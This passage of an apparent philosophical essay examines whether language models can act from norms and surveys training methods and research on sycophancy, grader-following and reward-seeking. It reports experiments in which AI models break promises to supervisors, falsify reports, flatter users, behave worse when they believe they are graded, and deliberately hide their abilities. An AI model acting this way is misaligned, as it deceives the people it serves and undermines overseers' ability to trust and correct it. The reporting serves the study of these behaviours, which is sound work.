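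Fleig-Goldstein holds that meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment. The claim that it is sufficient is doubtful. A chess program that searches less deeply as its clock runs down also adapts to its limits, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks it ought to win. A manipulative assistant could adapt just as skilfully to keep the nurse's approval. Meta-reflection is good evidence of what a system is aiming at, but an aim need not be a norm. The readiness to accept criticism that Bilgrami describes comes closer to what meta-reflection lacks.

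The two accounts also disagree about what looking inside models can reveal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hope it will show whether a principle motivates a model's behavior. Fleig-Goldstein expects that identifying a model's beliefs and desires this way will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and cites findings that some belief detectors fail on sentences as simple as negations. Those detectors date from 2022 and 2023, which makes them a weak basis for a forecast. An experimenter also may not need to identify a whole belief. It could be enough to show that suppressing one consideration changes the model's advice while suppressing another does not.

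### Grasping "ought" by mastering its role

A system can't act from a norm it doesn't understand, and one might suspect that a language model only knows where the word "ought" tends to occur. Inferentialists, most famously Robert Brandom, hold that to grasp a concept is to master its role in giving and asking for reasons. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a language model answering that the capital of France is Paris. The answer licenses some inferences and blocks others. Anyone who accepts it may conclude that Paris is in France, and can't also hold that the capital is Lyon.

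"You ought to report this error" has the same kind of role. It follows from facts about the dose and a rule about who reports errors. It implies that the nurse will owe someone an explanation if she stays silent, and it conflicts with the claim that the ward forbids her to report. On this view, a speaker who can draw these inferences, reject faulty ones and recognise what would defeat the claim understands it, whether or not the speaker is conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2026 article by Ryan Simonelli, *Sapience Without Sentience*, which defends an inferentialist account on which AI systems could have conceptual understanding without being conscious.

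How much this helps a language model depends on what counts as an inference. If only steps from one sentence to another count, a model could in principle learn all of them from text. Brandom also counts the steps from perceiving something to saying it and from saying something to doing it. On his view, the assistant would have to recognise an error when it reads a chart and act on its own judgements about what it ought to do. With access to the hospital's records and messaging system, it can do a version of both.

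Other readers of Brandom draw the opposite conclusion. In Brandom's game of reasons, speakers keep score of everyone's commitments and entitlements. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only produce candidate moves in this game, while people keep the score and decide what the moves are worth. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour can't show that a model takes part in the game, because understanding depends on normative statuses that current models lack.

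The claim about scorekeeping can partly be tested by experiment. If the nurse says that the doctor raised the dose and ten minutes later says that nobody changed it, a scorekeeper will notice that she can't stand by both statements. It will also notice when it has contradicted itself, and withdraw whatever depended on the statement it gives up. The claim about statuses is different, because on Brandom's account people acquire statuses partly by treating one another as committed. If a model lacks only this treatment, people could remove the obstacle by treating models differently, without changing the model itself.

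### GRACE

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't provide a design for a system with a sense of justice. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for a more modest system, an AI agent that stays within moral limits people can inspect and dispute. They complain that current systems "flatten" the questions of what would work and what is permissible into a single policy, so nobody can see which consideration produced an action or correct the moral part separately.

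GRACE has three modules. The Moral Module uses explicit logical rules to determine which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which can contain a language model, picks the most effective concrete action of a permissible type. The Guard checks that action and blocks it if it isn't permissible. A Moral Advisor outside the system, who might be a person or a committee, corrects it after mistakes.

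Each rule links a fact to a type of action that it favours, and some rules outrank others. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority over privacy. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Because his location is private, the Moral Module requires the rest of the system to protect it, so the assistant can't send help and does nothing.

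The Moral Advisor then objects in a fixed form, stating what the assistant did wrong, what it should have done and why. Here the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule that had applied.

Later the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule overrides privacy, but it isn't ranked against the rule about the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the danger or leaving the patient alone. In the example, the Decision-Making Module chooses to call for help, and the Guard checks that the call is to an emergency number.

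The example shows how one objection can change a system's later conduct in a way that anyone can trace. But the design leaves a lot to the advisor. The new rule ranks preventing any foreseeable harm, however slight, above privacy until the advisor objects again. The design also leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the module meant to pursue goals effectively. That module can at least estimate how much danger the patient is in, but Jahn and colleagues built the design to keep moral judgement separate from the pursuit of goals.

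GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, and its developers are working on a full one. They plan to measure how reliably it follows its norms, how much the moral guidance reduces its performance, and how well it incorporates advice from real overseers. They treat the system as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. GRACE may be a good way to make conduct dependable, but its dependability would not settle whether the agent inside it is committed to anything.

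### A rule-follower that answers to nobody

The hospital's assistant could run unattended and report every dosing error it finds, with no incentive to do so and without ever explaining itself. By the standard of robustness, it would be acting from the reporting norm. A follower of Habermas will object that it has not justified anything to anyone, because a rightness claim needs a hearer who can reject it and this assistant has none. Its firmness also doesn't show that the norm would survive discourse. If the nurse is right that the rule hides more errors than it reveals, the assistant will reliably do the wrong thing by following it.

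Unlike the lifeworld argument, this objection would apply equally to a perfectly principled human hermit. Habermas made a related complaint about Rawls, who derived principles of justice from a thought experiment that one person can carry out alone. GRACE only partly avoids the objection. Its Moral Module accepts reasons from the advisor, and Jahn and colleagues allow that the agent inside might in principle challenge the rules, but the advisor always makes the final decision.

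The best reply is that a sense of justice already involves justifying oneself to others. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls, someone with the first moral power recognises that she owes other people a justification and proposes terms that they could reasonably accept. They note that Habermas shares this ideal of mutual justification. The silent assistant falls short of it because it would have to answer the nurse's objections honestly, even when dodging them would get the form filed sooner. The demand for robustness therefore applies to giving reasons as well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people justify things to each other by exchanging propositions, which requires no particular feelings. Habermas's own conditions for argument also admit anyone who has something relevant to contribute, so it would be awkward for his followers to dismiss a good objection because a machine produced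 it.

This reply succeeds, I think it is fair to say, only by asking for more than reliability.

 A system could be incorruptible and still fail if it ignored good objections.

The reply also addresses only whether an AI can give justifications, and not whether it can be owed them. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account, the second moral power makes someone fit to receive a justification. Other people cannot help or hinder a being with no ends of its own, so they have no need to justify their actions to it. An assistant with only the first power could justify its advice to the nurse, but she would owe it no reasons in return. Habermas's strong form of communicative action requires more, because each party must be able to accept or refuse what the other proposes.

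Varying reasons and pressure separately, which distinguishes communicative from strategic speakers, could also distinguish these two standards. The experimenter would first raise the assistant's gain from breaking the norm. An assistant that then breaks it fails both standards. Next, she would hold the gain constant and have the nurse raise a good objection to the reporting rule in some conversations and an equally polite and confident bad one in others. An assistant that resists every incentive but treats both objections alike meets the bare standard of robustness, but a follower of Habermas would say that it merely obeys the norm.

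An assistant that responds only to the good objection does better, provided it changes its behavior as well as its words. It might still follow the rule, because the hospital has the authority to set it, but it should stop telling nurses that the rule is fair and pass the objection on to whoever can change it. If it retains what it learned, it should do the same on the next shift with a nurse who never raised the objection. No experiment of this kind could establish whether the nurse owes the assistant reasons in return, because that depends on whether the assistant has ends of its own and whether having them would make it her equal.

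## How AI systems are trained for dialogue and what each method rewards

For an assistant to give way to good objections and hold out against bad ones, its training has to favour that habit over others that look like it. Most training methods don't score this habit directly. They score whether people like a reply, whether it complies with a written document, wins an argument or leads to a correct answer, or whether a group will endorse it.

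### Comparisons between replies

In preference training, the reward model's scores for two replies, r_A and r_B, predict which one a rater will pick by the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The assistant could answer the nurse's remark about the noon order by apologising and withdrawing its advice (reply A) or by asking where she saw the order (reply B). If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.4, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.4 would give the same prediction. Training fits the scores to raters' choices, so if three raters in four pick A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

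Very different groups of raters can produce that gap. Each rater might waver and choose the apology three times in four. Or three-quarters of the raters might always choose it, while the rest, all nurses, never do. The nurses may have much better reasons, but the score is based only on which response each rater chose, so their view counts as just a quarter of the choices.

Many comparisons together can carry some information about the raters' reasons. If raters prefer the apology when the chart contains a noon order and the question when it doesn't, a reward model whose input includes the chart can learn that pattern, though it never receives the argument behind it. If the polite reply in the training data is nearly always also the justified one, the data don't show which quality the raters cared about.

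A stranger decides whether the assistant should have accepted the nurse's objection, usually without being able to ask her anything. Her own judgment is not used unless the developer also collects ratings from users.

Rathje's *Learning When Not to Measure* (2024) compares this kind of training with growing up. Children also learn from other people's approval, but adults explain to them why some acts are wrong, and those explanations can later help them reject a harmful custom. Rathje thought that developers were giving language models the feedback without the explanations, but that something like an "ethical compass" might still emerge. An obvious response is to train models on the explanations too.

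### Rules with and without their reasons

In the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), a model judged replies mostly by applying short principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful of two replies. Training therefore rewarded replies that were predicted to comply with these principles.

OpenAI described a different procedure, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and, before answering, reasons in writing about how the policy applies. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the best results. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy. In a final stage, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers, and these scores serve as the reward.

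Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026 as a long document that mostly explains its reasons to Claude, the company's language model. In one example, Anthropic writes that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does the person no good, might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook with commentary. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from companies that build on its models, and those companies' instructions above users'. It also tells models not to flatter people or change a factual answer to suit the way someone asks.

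Reasons help most in cases that the author of a rule didn't foresee. A judge who knows a rule's purpose can approve a reply that serves it but departs from the wording, which a judge who has only the wording will probably mark down. But the judge is still rewarding compliance with the rule's purpose and wording. A model could learn to cite purposes fluently because judges like it, and no one could tell this from the score.

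Explaining a rule also differs from letting someone argue against it. Anthropic says it wants to know where Claude disagrees with the constitution and that it might change its decisions as a result. But the constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and asks Claude to keep to them even when it finds the opposing argument plausible. This is sensible when many users are trying to talk a model into something dangerous, but it means that on these subjects the developer wants a model that can discuss an argument, and even concede that it has no answer to it, without acting on it.

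### Winning before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question in a zero-sum game, taking turns to make short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that even a judge who knew less than the debaters could reward the truth.

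In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right about 59% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 89% when two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater could reveal a pixel that didn't fit the other's claim.

Each debater is a strategic speaker, because its reward depends on the judge's decision and it loses by conceding a good point. The procedure can still work, just as a court can decide a case on the strength of the reasons it hears from lawyers who argue to win. Having an opponent seems to matter a great deal. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to win debates and found that judges answered questions more accurately as the debaters improved. They found no such benefit when they trained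 a single model to persuade a judge without an opponent, although in both cases the reward came from convincing the judge.

These tests had correct answers to check the judge against. If the question is whether a hospital's rule is fair, training can only reward what the judge finds convincing, and a debater may lose for challenging an assumption the judge has never questioned.

### Scoring the whole conversation

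A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, even if the question would save time later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *CollabLLM*. For each possible reply, they simulated the rest of the conversation several times with another model playing the user, and scored the reply by how well those conversations turned out. The reward covered task success and efficiency. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

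This method rewards whatever outcome the developer chooses to score. That could be a correct answer to a mathematics problem, regardless of how the model and the user reached it. It could also be a sale or the length of the conversation. Habermas's host, who tells a story to keep a guest from leaving, would score well on length. Training over many turns makes this kind of strategy easier to learn, because an early remark can earn reward for an effect much later in the conversation.

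### The Habermas Machine

The people whose views a system is supposed to express can also provide its training signal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It acts as a "caucus mediator", dealing with each person privately and then proposing something the whole group might accept.

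The groups usually had five members, who never spoke to each other. Each member had five minutes to write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A generative model, which DeepMind had trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, then drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each participant's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. DeepMind had trained it on earlier participants' rankings. The system then held a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes.

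The participants ranked the resulting statements, wrote private critiques of the winner, and ranked a new set of statements that took the critiques into account. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The round took about 15 minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

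Suppose five members of the nurse's ward use it to discuss the rule on reporting errors, and the reward model predicts these rankings:

| Staff | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep the rule | Report without punishment | Drop the rule |
| 2 | Drop the rule | Report without punishment | Keep the rule |
| 1 | Report without punishment | Keep the rule | Drop the rule |

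The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. Reporting without punishment beats both keeping the rule and dropping it by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. If the pairwise results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. It also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

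The staff might well have reached the same compromise in a meeting. But suppose two of them falsely wrote that managers had suspended a nurse for reporting an error. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so the claim could appear in the group statement, and could even help that statement win if their colleagues believed it.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member was trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, and neither side could revise its statement in response to critiques,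 so the comparison is weak evidence of how the machine would perform against an experienced mediator with more time.

In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put in more effort by then. To check, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the system that received the critiques and a version that didn't. These participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. Revision also gave dissenters more influence. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and by a measure based on the meaning of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

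Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, but didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, scores rose similarly when the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI. Participants reported no change in their view in about 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in about 30%.

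DeepMind also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that the groups' views shifted in the same direction on five of them. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Separate groups may have shifted together because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the model that wrote all their statements influenced them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the shifts, though their estimate doesn't rule out a modest one.

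### Endorsement and agreement

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine replaces argument between people with a prediction of their preferences. Participants write and vote alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The process also has to produce a winning statement, so it can't end with the group finding that its positions are irreconcilable. Habermas wanted participants to be open to agreement, which doesn't require them to reach it.

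This is mostly right about how the machine selects a statement. It chooses a draft based on how it predicts people will rank it, so a good reason helps only if it improves the predicted ranking. People may endorse a statement because its reasons persuade them, because it fairly summarises the disagreement, or because it is vague enough to offend nobody. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some users may endorse a statement as the result of a fair process without fully sharing its view. Such agreement is useful, but it falls short of Habermas's strong form, in which people accept a claim for the same reasons. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) raises the possibility that they trusted them because the system seemed objective.

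The objection is weaker as a description of the whole procedure, because participants usually gave reasons for their opinions and these went into the drafts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that writing critiques encourages people to think about what lies behind their first reactions, though it also calls the process very controlled because participants can't interact directly. Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of utilitarianism, saying they add up predicted agreement and choose the largest total. That criticism fits a 2022 predecessor better, because the Habermas Machine uses rankings and so doesn't have to assume that one person's enthusiasm can make up for another's dislike.

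Later technical work has not repeated the main experiments with people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a version of the machine with the open model Gemma 2 and used language models to score the results. The average score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50, so having more drafts to choose from brought no clear improvement. This casts some doubt on how much the simulated election adds in other versions, but a model's score is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

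The public has used related tools. *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Jigsaw, a Google unit, helped run an online "town hall" with 4,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky. According to Jigsaw, its software sorted residents' statements and votes into topics and areas of agreement.

### AI as a go-between

A system that can't raise validity claims might still help people raise theirs. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) defend such a role for AI summaries of public opinion. They think a population has no single will to measure, only more or less reasonable representations of what people want. A summary can therefore work like a compass, helping people see where they stand and argue about where to go, but it shouldn't make binding decisions for them.

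The clearest example is a chatbot that people use only before a discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them, then argued with each other without it. Their groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than those of groups that did no reflection, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members reflected unaided. These effects are modest, and the benefit was greatest where people disagreed.

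Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared AI mediators that stay in the conversation with novice human mediators. They found that the AI reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs, which give each side something it wants. A trade-off may be what two angry people need, but they can accept it without agreeing about who was right.

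The role becomes harder to defend when the AI speaks in someone's place. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then write opinions, propose statements and vote on their behalf, often while the users are away. Users can correct anything their agent has done. Opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649), although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the models' own tendencies rather than what the agents knew about their users. If so, the users were not really communicating with each other through their agents.

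A mediator with no opinions of its own still chooses the words people vote on, so Monti's worry about who controls those words applies here. The problem grows with the group, because a summary of a thousand opinions is hard to check. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues warn that rewarding endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in stages. People could then at least check whether their own table's summary was fair to them.

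### Rewarding a justified change of mind

None of these methods directly rewards a model for changing its mind for good reasons. In debate training, a model that concedes loses. The Habermas Machine revises its statement when participants object, but it judges a revision by how much it is likely to please the group, whether the objections were good or bad. Raters may reward a concession just because it is gracious. A written principle could require the model to change its mind when given good reasons, but the judge would still have to decide which reasons were good.

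In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had models discuss trivia questions with known answers and trained them to prefer replies that led towards the correct answer, whether that meant holding firm or giving way. Training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting correction, and training it only to accept persuasion made it easier to mislead. Training on both worked better.

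But rewarding correct answers doesn't always reward good reasoning. A model gets full credit if it gives up a false answer because of a terrible argument for the true one. It gets none if it gives up a true answer because of strong but misleading evidence, although a sensible person might have done the same.

To reward good judgement about reasons, a developer would have to grade the arguments separately from the conclusions. A program can do this in mathematics by checking every step of a formal proof. But when the nurse argues that the reporting rule hides more errors than it reveals, someone has to decide whether her argument is good before anyone can score the assistant for accepting it. The assistant then learns to accept the arguments that persuade the grader, and if the grader wrongly rejects hers, the assistant loses reward for accepting it.

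## Evidence on whether trained models argue or merely try to succeed

An assistant that has learned to accept whatever persuades its grader will often behave like one that has learned to weigh reasons, because graders often prefer good reasons. Experiments can distinguish the two by varying reasons and pressure separately, or by changing the judge. A speaker seeking agreement says the same thing whoever is judging, because changing the judge doesn't change whether the doctor raised the dose at noon. Researchers have tested language models in all these ways, mostly on questions of fact, where they can tell whether a change of mind was justified.

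### Flattery and human raters

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them without good grounds. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Human raters partly cause sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons that Anthropic uses for training and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

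A slight preference for agreeing replies among raters can become a strong one in the model. When raters choose an agreeing reply over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, a reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeing reply about 0.2 higher. If the starting model gave both replies the same probability and β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty chooses the agreeing reply about 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons bias the reward and then the policy, and proposes changing the training so that a model can't end up agreeing with users' opinions more than it did before.

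That remedy could also block some warranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more approving on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Raters were therefore partly rewarding models for agreeing with people who were right, so preference training doesn't necessarily teach models to flatter users.

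Flattery about right and wrong is the kind most relevant to the nurse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the nurse asks whether she was right to report a colleague, and the colleague asks whether the nurse was wrong, an assistant that says yes to both has made two rightness claims that it can't defend together. Sometimes there is an innocent explanation, since each of them may have left out whatever counts against them, but that seems unlikely to explain nearly half of all cases.

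### Deference that the reward never mentioned

Models can learn to defer to users even when nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation that George Price derived in 1970 for natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is 1 if a reply shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and T is the share of replies that show it. For each reply, ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when replies with the trait gain probability relative to the others. The trait then becomes more common, whether or not it contributed to their success.

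A hypothetical model can't do arithmetic and guesses on questions with four possible answers. The user suggests an answer each time, the suggestion is correct 75% of the time, and the model follows it in 40 replies out of 100. About 30 of those 40 replies will be correct, compared with about 5 of the other 60. If a training step makes every correct reply 10% more likely and every wrong one correspondingly less likely, the share of replies that follow the suggestion rises from 40% to about 42.5%. The share falls slightly if only 10% of the suggestions are correct, and doesn't change if 25% are, which is the rate expected by chance.

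Soubki and colleagues found much the same when they trained a very small language model on arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, switching answers when the hint changed. Wrong hints barely affected models trained with no hints or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes in how much wrong hints influenced the answers.

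Soubki and colleagues' term for the trait, sycophancy, is a little unfair, because the hints were good evidence during training. A model that is bad at arithmetic does well to follow hints that are right three times in four. Its mistake was to keep following them after they stopped being reliable. A grader who looks only at the final answer can't tell this reliance on hints from an understanding of the arithmetic. The equation can't predict how far the reliance will go, because it describes changes from one training step to the next, not over a whole run.

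### Good arguments and bare insistence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, such as "are you sure?", from evidence messages, which contain new information relevant to the question. According to the paper, training a model to resist flattery can make it worse at changing its mind when it should. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw the same problem with trivia questions. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score for resisting pressure.

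*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing, recommends testing the model with users who hold opposite views and measuring agreement separately from correctness. Otherwise a test may count politeness as giving in to the user.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests how often models that take pictures as well as text change their answers when challenged, and gives rates for both justified and unjustified changes. The experimenters asked the models about space and physics, then challenged their answers 32,270 times. They also repeated questions without any challenge and subtracted the changes that happened anyway. False assertions increased the rate of changed answers by between 6.18 and 72.8 percentage points. The models' accuracy on the original questions varied much less, from 41.3% to 68.9%.

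Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but it was the worst at accepting correction, at 15.36 points. Grok 4.6 gave way almost as rarely and accepted correction much more often. The nurse would be better off with an assistant that behaved like Grok, since one that behaved like Gemini might stand by its advice after she had correctly told it about the noon order. But the challenges were assertions without supporting arguments, so a model that accepted a true one may have looked at the picture again or may just have been unsure.

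In *Who Flips?* (2026), models faced counterarguments that they or other models had written. Those that had hedged more in their original answers were more likely to change them, as a reasonable person would be. How confident the counterargument sounded didn't straightforwardly predict whether it succeeded, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply yielding to tone. Phrases such as "upon reconsideration" were about six times as common in replies where the model changed its answer, though a model can write them without having reconsidered anything.

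Another finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that models weigh reasons. According to *Locating Sycophancy*, researchers who examined models' internal workings found that a plain statement of the user's opinion reliably produced agreement, while a claim to expertise made almost no difference. An unverified claim to be a nurse is weak evidence, but it is a better reason to believe someone about sedatives than the fact that they have an opinion. The same paper reports more encouraging results from 17 models, in which larger models and those trained in reasoning resisted flattery more, though alignment tuning weakened this resistance.

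Models also disagree with users in ways that users miss. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people read models' responses to false claims. After reading indirect pushback, English and German speakers rated the claim inaccurate only about 29% of the time. Explicit refutation raised this to 46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that combined affirmation with indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. An assistant may therefore keep to an unwelcome answer and still fail to communicate, because users can't accept or dispute an objection they haven't noticed.

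### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models' behaviour depends on who is judging. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

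The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate. It also mattered that the grader and the leaders wanted different things, because a model that learns only its grader's preferences may reasonably infer that everyone else shares them.

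Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. It did so in these shares of runs:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one run, the late version described its plan in its written reasoning as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", then carried it out. This is close to a textbook case of latently strategic action, because a promise serves this purpose only if the supervisor takes it seriously. The 9% figure isn't very reassuring either, since a model that keeps a promise because its grader favors honesty may break the next one if the grader's preferences change.

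Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where models could falsify reports. They also tested conflicts over pure style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was among those other sources, so the later versions weren't just following every document more closely.

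All this evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong user's attempt at a replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training. This null result is hard to interpret, because the invented documents may not have changed what the model believed, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own procedure many times before it worked reliably. Still, the result counts against assuming that reward training always makes a model aim at the score.

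The same model may behave differently depending on whether its task appears to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of the tasks were faulty or impossible, and the model learned to cheat. Outside graded tasks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the prompt said it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible. A single verdict on whether this model acts strategically would be misleading. The hospital would want to know whether the assistant would treat advising a nurse as a graded task.

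### Why reward-seeking might spread

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that a pattern of thought spreads in training to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The pattern's initial likelihood also matters. Reward-seeking may start out rare, but it has an advantage over more specialised habits, such as tricks for passing coding tests, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any graded task.

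This suggests that more varied training should favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* hypothesises. In its mathematical model, even a very unlikely habit of thinking about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more variety favours strategies that work across many tasks.

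If that is right, developers face an awkward choice, because they vary the training to make a model good at many things. But honesty is also a general strategy where graders reward it consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on truthfulness, humility about what one knows, fairness and similar traits. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and sycophancy. Harmful prompts affected it much less than they did the comparison model, though it still followed helpful instructions. This is roughly how one would want a speaker to respond to pressure and direction, but a model can follow good instructions without being persuaded by good arguments.

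### Convincing answers and unmentioned shortcuts

A grader that can't check an answer may end up rewarding whatever sounds right. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges gained no accuracy when a model trained to persuade them had no opponent. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a later experiment on a model that had learned to hide its abilities. Researchers tried to recover those abilities with reward training under a weaker supervisor, but the model learned to produce convincing wrong answers, and almost no runs brought real improvement on difficult mathematics. The method worked much better when they first trained the model to imitate the supervisor's answers. So persuasion can emerge as a goal in practice even where developers wanted correct solutions, though a model that has already learned to hide its abilities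 is an unusual case.

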